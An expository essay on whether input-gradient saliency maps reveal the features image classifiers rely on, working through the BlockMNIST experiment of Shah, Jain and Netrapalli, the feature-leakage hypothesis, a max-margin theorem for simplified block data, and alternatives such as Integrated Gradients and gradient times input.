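# Whether input gradients highlight the features a classifier actually uses

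## What an input gradient measures and what it is taken to show

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". Nearly all such classifiers are now neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on labelled examples. Nobody can tell from those constants which part of a picture led to the label. Researchers instead compute the input gradient, which measures how fast the network's score for the label changes as each pixel changes. They draw it as a heat map and take the bright places to be the ones that mattered. The gradient is exact and quick to compute, but this interpretation of it is an assumption about neural networks. The sharpest tests of that assumption use data where researchers decided in advance which part of the picture would carry the information.

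### Logits, loss and gradient

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Training aims to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on an example with a known label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

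The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of an output score with respect to each input value, taken at one input. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it has 150,528 entries, one for each colour channel of each pixel. An attribution map, or saliency map, gives each input value a score meant to show its importance for one prediction. The simplest such map uses the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) differentiate the logit of the predicted class and rank the input values by the magnitude of their derivatives. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) brought the method to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they keep the largest magnitude among each pixel's three colour channels.

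In a simple example with two inputs, the logit of class A is x₁x₂ and the logit of class B is always 0. At the input (3, 0.5), the score for A is 1.5. Its derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 0.5, and its derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which is 3, so the input gradient is (0.5, 3). Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.005, and raising x₂ by 0.01 raises it by 0.03. If both inputs rise by 0.01, the gradient predicts an increase of 0.035, while the true increase is 0.0351. The difference of 0.0001 is the product of the two changes, which is negligible when both are small. The error is much greater for large changes. Setting both inputs to zero lowers the score by 1.5, but extrapolating from the gradient gives a fall of 3.

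So an input gradient is the first-order change in the score for a very small change of the input, at the point where the input happens to lie. It is easy to forget how little that is. In the example the gradient puts x₂ six times above x₁, yet setting either one to zero on its own takes the score from 1.5 to 0. The entries also depend on units. Record x₂ in units a tenth of the size, so that its value becomes 5, and its derivative drops to 0.3, below that of x₁. (Pixels share a scale, so this matters less for pictures than for a table of ages and incomes.)

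The loss also has an input gradient. Softmax gives class A a probability of about 0.82 here, so if A is the correct label, the loss is about 0.20 and its gradient is about (−0.09, −0.55). This is the logit gradient multiplied by −0.18, which is the probability minus 1. The two gradients rank the inputs in the same order only because the logit of B is constant. In a network where many logits vary, the rankings can differ.

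Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logit gradients by any amount without changing the probabilities, the loss or the gradients of the loss. In the example, subtracting 3x₂ from both logits changes the gradient for A from (0.5, 3) to (0.5, 0) but leaves every probability the same at every input. This does not invalidate the experimental evidence against gradient maps, because Shah and colleagues found that their results on benchmark images also hold for gradients of the loss.

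### From sensitivity to importance

Researchers treated a score's sensitivity to an input as an explanation of the prediction before there were deep image classifiers. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed explaining single predictions with the gradient of the class probability. They read the sign of each entry as the direction of a feature's influence and its size as the amount. On the classic iris dataset, the explanations were opposite for two species that the classifier had to distinguish from *Iris versicolor*, because *Iris setosa* has a smaller petal area than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has a larger one. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would not have shown this difference. Readers can also check these explanations against botany, since the data consist of only four measurements of a well-known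 flower.

Simonyan and colleagues, working with photographs, began with the linear case, where a score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the magnitude of each weight defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the entries of the input gradient. Large entries therefore mark the pixels where a small change would move the score most, and Simonyan and colleagues wrote that "one can expect" these pixels to lie on the object.

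The weakest step is the expectation that input gradients show which features a classifier uses. This is unclear even for a linear model, where a large weight on a pixel whose value is zero adds nothing to the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that practitioners regularly inspect the product of weight and value when debugging linear models. Weight alone and weight times value are both reasonable notions of importance, but they give different maps.

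Simonyan and colleagues had evidence that their maps find objects. They used each map's brightest pixels to seed a program that cuts out regions by colour, drew a box around the result, and entered the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, which is respectable for a network trained only on image labels; the winner, which also trained on location labels, had an error rate of 29.9%. But finding an object doesn't show that the network used it to classify the image, since a network can recognise a gazelle by the savannah behind it.

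A textbook from September 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, still describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". Shah and colleagues stated this idea in a form that an experiment could refute. Their assumption (A), the gradient-magnitude assumption, is that input coordinates with larger gradients "are more relevant for model prediction compared to coordinates with smaller input gradient magnitude".

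Several better-known methods start from the same derivatives:

- Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, to the input x, and multiplies each entry by the distance that coordinate has moved: (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.
- SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, introduced to clean up speckled maps, averages the gradients of many copies of the input, each with fresh random noise.
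- Guided Backprop, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, computes the derivative layer by layer in the usual way but sets negative values to zero as it goes back through the network, so that the outcome is, in their own description, "an imputed version" of a gradient.

Shah and colleagues hold that such methods assume some modified version of (A), explicitly or implicitly. Evidence for or against the plain gradient does not necessarily apply to all of them, so each variant needs its own test. At the input (3, 0.5) of the hand calculation, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the two inputs 0.75 each, whereas the plain gradient gave 0.5 and 3. With a baseline of (3, 0), x₂ gets the whole 1.5. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the same product of two inputs to argue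 that both Integrated Gradients results are valid, each relative to its own baseline.

### Three meanings of "the feature the model uses"

"Relevant for model prediction" can mean at least three things. A part of the input may be label-informative, meaning it is statistically associated with the correct label. This is a property of the data, independent of any model. The model may also depend on that part, meaning that replacing it in a specified way changes the model's output. Or the score may be locally sensitive to it, which is the only one of the three that the gradient measures.

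A small made-up classifier pulls them apart. It has three inputs. Both a and b equal 2 in every example of class one and 0 in every example of class zero, while c is a random number between −1 and 1 with no relation to the label. Suppose that the trained model computes the score

1 − ReLU(1 − a) + 0.1c,

where ReLU(t) is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise, and predicts class one when the score exceeds 0.5. The first part, which Sundararajan and colleagues use as an example of their own, rises from 0 at a = 0 to 1 at a = 1 and is flat from there on. Scores for class one lie between 0.9 and 1.1, scores for class zero between −0.1 and 0.1, and every prediction is right. For the intervention, swap one input at a time for its value in an example of the other class, and watch the predicted class.

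| Input | Associated with the label? | Does the swap change the predicted class? | Gradient at a class-one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | 0 |
| b | yes | no | 0 |
| c | no | no | 0.1 |

The gradient map highlights only c, the one input that carries no information and cannot change a prediction. For the same model at an example of class zero, the slope in a is 1 and the map ranks a first. The model does depend on c if the output is taken to be the score, since swapping c moves the score by up to 0.2. A claim of dependence therefore has to name both the intervention and the output.

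Input a is an example of saturation, which Smilkov and colleagues describe as a strong global effect with a small local derivative. Baehrens and colleagues had already noted that their explanation vector is zero wherever the probability is flat. Integrated Gradients was designed largely to fix this problem. With a baseline of a = 0, it assigns a the full change from 0 to 1.

Input b is more likely to mislead someone designing an experiment, because it is perfectly informative but the model ignores it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gives a medical example. A model that predicts cancer from X-ray images could use the timestamp printed on some of them, or it could rely only on medical features, as doctors do. In the second case, a correct map should not highlight the timestamp. A model's prediction can also depend on something independent of the label,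 such as a white border on randomly chosen images. Such dependence need not be a mistake, since a suppressor variable has no association with the label but still improves prediction by letting the model cancel noise in another input.

Which meaning matters depends on what the map is for. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, made this distinction for Shapley values, a family of attribution methods borrowed from game theory. They compared two ways of treating the features that a calculation leaves out and found that one did better for a model of credit risk and the other for biological discovery. They concluded that the choice depends on whether the user wants to be true to the model or to the data. Someone checking a classifier for a shortcut wants to be true to the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) describes that person's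 task as inferring how the model depends on a feature within some small distance of an example. Even this requires more than a gradient, which describes only the limit as the distance goes to zero.

Sarpong and Commey class all gradient-based methods as associational rather than causal. This is right about effects in the world, since the slope of a risk score with respect to blood pressure does not predict what treatment would do. It seems too strong as a claim about the model itself. Changing an input slightly and recomputing the score is an intervention, and the gradient correctly measures its effect. But the change is so small that its effect may not predict what happens when a whole object is replaced.

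### Why photographs cannot settle it

Testing whether (A) holds for a network trained on photographs requires knowing which pixels the network relies on, which is what the map was supposed to reveal. It has therefore long been unclear how to interpret speckled maps, which raw gradients tend to produce on photographs. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the maps' agreement with regions a person would pick out is "rough at best". They write that the scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision, or that the gradient may be a poor measure of importance. They support the second explanation by showing that a pixel's derivative can differ widely between two images that look identical to a person and that the network classifies alike. But they had no ground truth for scoring the smoothed maps, so they judged them by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather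 than the background.

Scoring a map against hand-drawn boxes around the object measures how well it matches human expectation, which is different from faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model computes. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which their method also marked the leaf. The leaf may well have helped the network, but a box-based score would count it as an error. The other common test is to scramble the highest-ranked pixels and see whether the classifier's score falls. This produces images unlike anything in training, so the score may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of separated artefacts of altering the image from faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. They instead proposed axioms that any method should satisfy, which can rule a method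 out but do not show what a particular network relies on.

Experimenters therefore plant features in the data so that they know where each feature is and how it relates to the label. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which calls the ground truth in real-world datasets "fundamentally ill-defined", pastes circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scenes do not predict the class, so the paper counts any attribution to them as an error and assumes that the network's decision depends on the shape. This is reasonable but still an assumption, because planting a feature determines what is informative about the label but does not determine what the trained network depends on.

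*AttributionLab* (2023) gives an example of that gap using a dataset of two classes with one image each. One image has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge, and the other has a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The trained network reached 100% accuracy. It still scored 100% when shown only the edge objects, but scored 50%, or chance, when shown only the central ones. Anyone who assumed the network used both objects would have wrongly marked down a map for leaving the centre dark.

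A planted feature therefore needs a second check, on the trained network itself, before it can serve as a standard for gradient maps. Planting a decoy also helps, because highlighting it would be a clear error. Shah and colleagues did this in BlockMNIST, a dataset that places a handwritten digit that determines the label beside a patch that carries no information about it.

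## Digits beside an uninformative patch: the BlockMNIST experiment

The digits in BlockMNIST come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Shah and colleagues stack two blocks of that size to make an image 56 pixels tall and 28 wide. The signal block is an MNIST 0 or 1, which determines the image's class. The null block is a square with its diagonals drawn in, and it is the same for both classes. Each block is equally likely to be on top.

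The design imitates photographs in two ways. The digit's position varies between images because the object in a photograph can be anywhere in the frame. The null block contains lines instead of being empty because backgrounds share edges and other simple patterns with objects, and in the background those patterns carry no information about the label.

### The blanking check

Shah and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a ResNet18 on these images. The MLP connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer. ResNet18 is an 18-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Both reached 99.99% accuracy on test images.

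They infer from that accuracy that the predictions rest solely on the signal block, which goes a little too far. A network that predicted the label from the patch alone could not be this accurate, because the patch is the same for both labels. But the patch could still shift the score too little to change the answer. It could also help the network locate the digit, since a patch at the bottom means the digit is on top.

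Their other check is therefore more valuable. They set every pixel of the null block to zero, reran the trained networks, and found the same prediction on almost every image. This establishes independence from the block only for blanking and only for the predicted class, though most studies with planted features establish less. The paper does not report how far the logits moved, so the scores could still depend partly on the block.

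Given this evidence about the digit's role, the gradient-magnitude assumption (A) predicts larger gradients on the digit than on the patch.

### Gradients in both blocks

For the standard ResNet18 and the standard MLP, the gradient maps mark both blocks. Shah and colleagues print 40 example images, and the null block lights up throughout. They describe what appears there as digit-like features, so the maps do more than trace the outline of the patch. (Networks of the same two kinds that they trained on deliberately perturbed images mark only the digit.)

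Shah and colleagues rank the pixels of each test image by gradient magnitude, take the top k per cent, and compute the share that falls in the null block, averaged over the test set. Each block has half the pixels, so the share would be about 50% at every k if the ranking were random. If the map satisfied (A), the share would be close to zero when k is small. They report that the share is significantly greater for standard networks than for those trained on perturbed images.

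They call this a proxy metric, which is fair because it counts pixels regardless of what they depict. A faint digit drawn over the patch and random speckle in the same place would score alike.

Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with 2 against 4, 3 against 7, and all ten digits as ten classes. The effect might otherwise have been peculiar to 0 against 1. A 0 is hollow and a 1 is a single stroke, so a network could tell them apart by a crude cue such as ink in the middle of the block. No single cue of that kind would be enough to separate all ten digits.

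*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) repeated the experiment with Integrated Gradients in place of the plain gradient, on the grounds that saturation makes the plain gradient unreliable. The standard network, with 99.12% accuracy, again had attributions in both blocks. This repetition by other researchers is useful because the public code page of Shah, Jain and Netrapalli describes notebooks for photographs and simple synthetic data but does not mention BlockMNIST.

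The same paper measures the effect by taking the square root of the sum of squared attributions in the null block and averaging over images. The standard network scores 3.657, but this number is hard to interpret. Doubling all of a network's logits would double the measure without changing any prediction. Squaring also removes the signs of the attributions, so the measure can be large even when positive and negative attributions cancel and the patch as a whole makes no difference. Finally, the paper assumes that the ideal value is zero, which is the point in dispute once the gradient is read as an answer to a "what if" question.

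### When the digit never moves

Shah and colleagues attribute the marks in the null block to what they call feature leakage. On this hypothesis, a standard network's gradient for one image highlights where the informative feature is in that image and where it is in other images in the dataset. The gradient map for an image with a 1 on top is bright in the lower half because other images have their digits there.

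BlockMNIST-Top, a second dataset used to test this, always has the digit on top and the patch at the bottom. When standard networks of both kinds are trained on these images, their gradients highlight the digit and not the patch, and a smaller share of the top-ranked pixels lies in the patch than with BlockMNIST. The result also holds for the other two pairs of digits and for all ten classes.

This is a good control because so little changes. An image with a 1 on top and a patch below could belong to either dataset, yet the two networks, which differ only in the rest of their training data, produce different maps for it. If the patch's lines had large gradients simply because they are edges, they would have them in BlockMNIST-Top as well. The same would be true if the gradients of ordinary networks were too diffuse to separate digit from patch.

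However, the control changes two things at once. The lower half never holds a digit, and the network no longer has to handle a digit that moves. A dataset with three positions, where the digit alternates between two of them and the third is always uninformative, would separate these changes. Shah and colleagues prove a theorem for simplified block data that includes positions that are always uninformative, and the gradient at those positions is zero.

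The control may be surprising because ResNet18 applies the same filters everywhere in the image. A filter that detects part of a 1 at the top should also detect it at the bottom, so the gradient should be sensitive to both halves even if every training digit was on top.

Shah and colleagues found that networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top score 100% when the digit is at the top but only about 55% when it is at the bottom, where guessing would give 50%. They attribute the drop to the image border, because convolution ignores position only for objects far enough from it. Each unit in the last layers of a ResNet responds to a large region of the image, and near the border that region extends past the edge, which changes the unit's response. In an image made of two blocks, the digit is always close to the top or bottom edge. They also cite earlier work in which convolutional networks learned filters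 that respond only at particular absolute positions.

The 55% accuracy also supports the dark lower half of the gradient map. A network insensitive to the lower half would in effect receive the same image every time, with a patch on top, so it would always give the same answer and be right about half the time. The test is imperfect because it also puts a patch where this network has only had digits, which could itself disturb the prediction.

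### Other explanations and other maps

Shah and colleagues considered whether poor gradient maps might be partly left over from a network's random initial weights, if training doesn't remove much of that randomness. They compared the gradient at every pixel before and after training on four standard image datasets. The values after training were at least ten times as large and had no correlation with the values before. BlockMNIST-Top is also evidence against this explanation, since those networks start from random weights too, but their gradient maps are dark over the patch.

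Curvature is another possible cause. The output of an ordinary network bends sharply as the input changes, which can make its gradient erratic. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* tested two remedies on BlockMNIST. Replacing the network's sharp-cornered units with smooth ones lowered the leakage measure from 3.657 to 3.533, and penalising curvature during training raised it to 4.258. The paper concludes that curvature is not the cause. Comparisons between networks on this measure are rough because of the scale problem described above, but neither remedy came close to removing the effect.

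If leakage came from a defect in the plain gradient, a better attribution method might avoid it. Shah and colleagues tried five others on the standard networks. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad (with three levels of noise) and Guided Backprop are variants of the gradient. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and distributes it backwards through the network, from each unit to the units that fed it. Occlusion uses no derivatives. It covers a small square of the image, here 5 or 10 pixels wide, and records how the score changes.

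All five methods marked the null block as well as the digit, for both the MLP and ResNet18. On BlockMNIST-Top they marked only the digit, except for LRP on ResNet18, which still marked the null block even though leakage cannot be the reason there. On some ordinary BlockMNIST images, LRP on ResNet18 marked only the null block. Shah and colleagues call both LRP results surprising and do not explain them. LRP's marks on the null block of a ResNet are therefore poor evidence for the leakage hypothesis, although its results for the MLP fit the pattern.

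The paper's occlusion results deserve more attention than they get. Covering a small part of the patch evidently moves the score, while blanking the whole patch almost never changes the predicted class. These findings are compatible because a score can move a long way without changing the prediction. A half-covered patch also has a new shape, which may be closer to a digit than either the full patch or an empty block. Heat maps show relative brightness, so small effects can look large. Still, the occlusion maps suggest that the score depends somewhat on the patch, and that reporting the logits would have made the blanking check more informative.

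### Whether the marks are a mistake

The main objection to the experiment is that a large gradient in the uninformative patch may be accurate. The digit can appear in either half of a BlockMNIST image, so the network has to recognise digits in both positions. Suppose an image has a 1 on top. Changing a few strokes of the patch below so that it began to resemble a 0 might well lower the score for class 1, and a large gradient at those strokes would correctly measure that effect.

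Shah and colleagues accept most of this. They agree that the gradients of standard networks "incorporate counterfactual changes in the null block", and that this seems natural in hindsight. But they reply that people normally use an attribution map to find the parts of the given image that were most relevant to the prediction. Someone who does this and sees a bright null block will conclude that the patch was evidence for the label, when the blanking check shows that it was not.

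Some specialists have made this misreading. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, define feature leakage as a classifier's reliance on uninformative artefacts. They cite an Integrated Gradients map as evidence that the standard BlockMNIST network uses the patch in its decisions. To repair this supposed fault, they edit the network's weights so that an image with the artefact produces the same internal features as a cleaned version. With a single cleaned image, their leakage score falls from 3.597 to 2.417 and accuracy falls from 99.17% to 99.03%.

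A lower leakage score after the edit does not show that the BlockMNIST network relied on the patch before it. The network was already right 99.17% of the time, so it had few errors to repair, and the blanking check on the networks of Shah and colleagues suggests very little reliance on the patch. The same method does work very well on deliberately implanted backdoors, where the faulty behaviour is visible in the predictions.

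The reply works as a warning, but it does not make the gradient wrong. The disagreement is over what (A) means by "relevant for model prediction". The bright null block in BlockMNIST is a clear counterexample to (A) if a pixel is relevant only when removing it would change the prediction, but not if it is relevant whenever some change to it could alter the score. The first meaning seems better for judging heat maps, because people present them as explanations of a prediction the network has already made about an unaltered image.

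The two meanings need different tests. Blanking the patch tests whether its presence mattered, while pasting a second digit over it would test whether the network responds to digits in that half when another digit is present. Shah and colleagues report only the blanking test.

A hypothetical network applies the same digit detector to each half of an image and adds the two outputs. The detector outputs +4 for a clear 1, −4 for a clear 0, and 0 for either the patch or an empty block. The network predicts class 1 when the total is positive and class 0 when it is negative. In this example, the top half of the image contains a somewhat faint 1, for which the detector outputs +3.

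| Lower block | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| the patch, as in the original | 3 | 1 |
| empty | 3 | 1 |
| a clear 1 | 7 | 1 |
| a clear 0 | −1 | 0 |

Blanking the lower half of the image changes neither the network's prediction nor its score, but pasting a 0 there reverses the prediction. Both results are correct for this network, and either one alone is incomplete. Blanking helps explain why the network answered "1", while pasting shows whether someone could change that answer by drawing in the lower half.

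A trained network might not behave like this one. No training image contains two digits, so the data doesn't determine how the network should treat them. It might favour the bolder digit, or the upper one, or produce a score unlike any it gives to normal images. Blanked images are also absent from the training data, but that matters less here, because an image's unfamiliarity can more easily explain a changed prediction than an unchanged one.

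In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) tested something between the two by disturbing the uninformative part with noise. Drawing on BlockMNIST, they added the letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor, then put noise on only the digit or only the letter and compared how far the output moved. A standard ResNet18 was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit.

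This bears directly on gradients because, when very faint random noise is added to a region, the expected squared change in the score is the noise variance times the sum of the squared gradient entries there. If the result of Srinivas and colleagues holds for noise that faint, the standard network's gradient was smaller over the distractor than over the digit. Their images differ from BlockMNIST, so the result does not transfer exactly. Still, a map can mark both regions unequally, and the difference is hard to judge by looking at a heat map.

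Noise rarely produces a digit, so it cannot replace the pasting experiment. A successful pasting experiment would not fully justify relying on the gradient either, because a pasted digit is very different from the original patch. In the made-up network, the detector could be flat around the patch, with a gradient of zero, and still output −4 for a clear 0. Standard networks are not flat there because of how they solve the task.

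## Why a standard network's gradient covers every place the signal could be

The BlockMNIST maps don't show how a standard network combines the two halves of an image. Shah and colleagues therefore designed simpler data for which they could work out mathematically what training should produce. The network they derived adds up the contributions from every place where the signal could be. It classifies perfectly, and its gradient points in the same direction for every input.

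### The simplified data

An input is a row of d blocks, where d is even and every block is a list of numbers of the same length. To make an example, Shah and colleagues draw a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and pick one of the first d/2 blocks at random. That block receives a fixed pattern u*, of length 1, multiplied by the label, so the two classes share a pattern and differ in its sign. Every block also receives a random vector gᵢ of length at most 1, scaled down by a noise level η. With the signal in block j, the input is

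x = [ηg₁, …, yu* + ηgⱼ, …, ηg_d].

The blocks in the second half never contain the signal. Shah and colleagues compare them to the patch in BlockMNIST, but this seems wrong, because the patch always lies where other images have a digit. The patch is more like a first-half block that is empty in the given input, and BlockMNIST has no counterpart to the second half.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum ⟨r, x⟩ of the input x with weights r, adds a constant bias b, replaces a negative result with zero (the ReLU step), and multiplies by an output weight w. The score f(x) is the average of w × ReLU(⟨r, x⟩ + b) over all neurons, and its sign is the predicted label.

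Theorem 1 of the paper concerns such a network with infinitely many neurons and data with η below 1/(10d). It states that some max-margin classifier for these data has a gradient that, at every input, has the same nonzero length in each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero in the rest. The gradient is therefore as large in the empty blocks where the signal could have been as in the block that holds it.

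The noise condition is strict enough to keep the total noise across the d/2 possible positions, which is at most ηd/2, below 1/20. A sum over all the positions therefore never loses more than 5% of the signal.

### Why training should favour a large margin

A classifier's margin is the smallest value of y × f(x) over all examples, and it is positive when every prediction is right. Doubling all the weights would raise the margin without changing any prediction, so margins are comparable only between networks whose weights are on the same scale. The theorem therefore requires every neuron to have a norm of 1, so the squares of its weights and bias add up to 1.

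Training with cross-entropy favours a large margin, even though the loss has no explicit margin term. Cross-entropy is never exactly zero, so larger weights still reduce it once every prediction is right. For a linear classifier, *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) describes how the weights grow without limit while their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier. Late in training, nearly all the loss comes from the examples with the smallest margins, so further steps mostly increase those margins. Researchers call such a preference among equally accurate solutions the implicit bias of gradient descent.

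For wide networks, Shah and colleagues rely on *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020). Chizat and Bach prove that if training converges in direction, it converges to a max-margin classifier, but whether it does converge is an open question. Their main theorem also requires activation functions without a sharp corner, which rules out ReLU. They offer a separate result for ReLU as a first step, under an extra assumption that they call "arguably too strong".

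Theorem 1 therefore rests on an account of training that is plausible but incomplete. Chizat and Bach's simulations with 1,000 ReLU neurons agree with this account, but in one run that started from large weights, the network first approached a different classifier and reached the max-margin one only later. Their theory doesn't give a rate of convergence when both layers are trained, so it can't be used to estimate how close a network is to the limit when training stops.

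### Two neurons that add up the blocks

The max-margin classifier in the proof contains only two distinct neurons, each making up half of the network. The first has a positive output weight, a positive bias, and input weights that repeat u* in each of the first d/2 blocks and are zero elsewhere. Its weighted sum therefore adds up the signal from every possible position. The second neuron has the same bias, but its input and output weights have the opposite sign. Examples labelled +1 activate the first neuron and examples labelled −1 activate the second.

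When one neuron is active, the gradient of the score is a positive multiple of that neuron's output weight times its input weights. The output weight and the input weights both change sign from one neuron to the other, so their product is the same for both. The gradient at every input is therefore proportional to the same vector, which has a copy of u* in each of the first d/2 blocks and zeros in the others. The theorem's claim about block lengths follows from this.

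To prove that no other network has a larger margin, Shah and colleagues use a criterion from Chizat and Bach that amounts to an equilibrium in a game. One player picks neurons to make the average of y × f(x) as large as possible, and an opponent decides which examples count towards that average. If neither can gain by changing strategy, the neurons have the maximum margin. Here, the opponent chooses an even mix of the hardest examples, in which the noise works against the label in every possible position.

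The best neuron for that mix gives every possible position the same weight. Weight on the second half of the blocks increases the norm without raising the average. In a neuron with a positive output weight, a negative weight on a possible position lowers the average, and flipping its sign raises it. If two positions have unequal weights, replacing both with their mean keeps the total the same but reduces the sum of squares, which leaves room within the norm limit to raise all the weights.

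### The case of ten numbers

Shah and colleagues also trained networks on the smallest interesting version of these data, with d = 10, one number per block, u* = 1 and no noise. An input has +1 or −1 in one of the first five places and zeros everywhere else, so only ten different inputs exist. Up to a constant factor, the two-neuron classifier computes the sum

S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅,

which equals the label. Its gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) at all ten inputs. (The exact score bends at S = 1 and S = −1, where its slope halves, but the direction of the gradient is the same on both sides of the bend.)

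For the input with +1 in third place, setting that number to zero lowers the sum from 1 to 0 and leaves the classifier with no answer, while zeroing any of the other nine changes nothing. The gradient nevertheless ranks five numbers equally, so it does not show where the signal is.

Trained networks of finite size behaved the same way. The gradients of standard networks with 10,000 hidden neurons gave equal weight to all five places the signal could be and none to the other five. Linear models did too, but a linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so theirs could not change with the signal's location. A ReLU network's gradient can differ from input to input, and when Shah and colleagues trained networks of the same design on perturbed inputs, the gradients marked only the signal.

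Arithmetic explains why ordinary training doesn't arrive at the solution with the clean map. A network can produce a clean map with ten neurons, one for each position and sign, with slightly negative biases that keep each neuron inactive unless its own signal is present.

| Network | Share of neurons active for one input | Weight on the signal's position | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mirrored neurons that add five places | 1/2 | 0.289 | 0.204 |
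| Ten separate detectors | 1/10 | just under 0.707 | just under 0.05 |

Every neuron in the table has norm 1. A detector can concentrate its weight on one place, but nine-tenths of that network is inactive for any given input. The adding neurons spread their weight over five places. This reduces the weight on each place less than might be expected, to 0.289, because the norm sums squares. The adding neurons also benefit from a positive bias of 0.289, which detectors with negative biases lack. Positive biases would raise the margin of the separate detectors to 0.071, but the detectors for empty places would then be active too, and the map would no longer be clean.

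### Multiplying the gradient by the input

Multiplying the gradient by the input, a method already familiar from linear models, seems to be an easy remedy. When the signal is +1 in the third place, the first five entries of the product are (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The product picks out the right position for all ten inputs. It also still works with the noise that the theorem allows, since with d = 10 the noise in an empty place is below 0.01.

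It works because the empty places contain almost nothing, and an image with a patch in it is different. Suppose each block holds two numbers, the signal is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and every other block in the first half contains a patch (1, −1). A network that adds all the numbers in the first half still classifies every input correctly, because each patch adds up to zero. For an input with a positive signal, the map looks like this:

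| | Signal block | Each patch |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Gradient × input | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Change in score if the whole block is zeroed | −2 | 0 |
| Change in score if only its first number is zeroed | −1 | −1 |

A heat map of gradient magnitudes would colour the signal and the patch the same, even though removing a whole patch doesn't change the score. Adding up the signed gradients within each block correctly gives 2 for the signal and 0 for the patch, but this works only if we know where the blocks are and the patch cancels exactly.

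The last two rows of the table may also explain why covering part of the patch mattered more on BlockMNIST than blanking all of it. The example fits another BlockMNIST result, that Integrated Gradients marked the patch, because Integrated Gradients is identical to gradient times input for a linear score and a baseline of zero.

Multiplying the gradient by the input has its own flaw on images with a black background. Black pixels have the value 0, so their product is always zero. The resulting map therefore can't highlight the empty middle of a handwritten 0, even though ink there would suggest a 1.

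### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 shows that a max-margin classifier with this gradient exists, but not that it is the only one, so training might in principle reach another with an equally large margin and a cleaner map. For the noise-free data with d = 10, the equilibrium argument can rule this out, although Shah and colleagues do not use it that way. Any max-margin network must do as well as possible against the opponent's mix of examples. Only the two mirrored neurons achieve that, because unequal weights do less well for the same norm. The two neurons must also be present in equal shares, or one class would have a smaller margin than the other.

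In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) prove a stronger result for similar networks that have no biases and use leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative values instead of replacing them with zero. They assume that a linear classifier can separate the data and that for every example x the data also contain −x with the opposite label. The noise-free block data meet both requirements. Every max-margin network is then linear, so its gradient is the same at every input and gives equal weight to all the possible positions.

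Lyu and colleagues also prove, rather than assume, that training reaches this solution, given some technical conditions, small enough initial weights, and steps so small that training is effectively continuous. The network does not have to be infinitely wide. With m neurons, training succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2^−(m−1), which is 99.8% for ten neurons.

The max-margin premise can fail. According to the same paper, adding three well-chosen examples to any linearly separable dataset can steer training to a classifier whose margin is not the largest possible. But that classifier still has a linear boundary, and its gradient still points in the same direction for all inputs, so its gradient map would not necessarily be better.

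Two more recent papers cover related cases. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) studies orthogonally separable data, where each example could serve as the weights of a perfect linear classifier. Block data narrowly miss that condition, because two noise-free examples with signals in different places have an inner product of exactly zero. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that the solution of a ReLU network depends on a subset of the training examples in a way that a linear model's does not. However, it studies regression under a squared loss, which has a finite target, so the argument about ever-growing weights does not apply.

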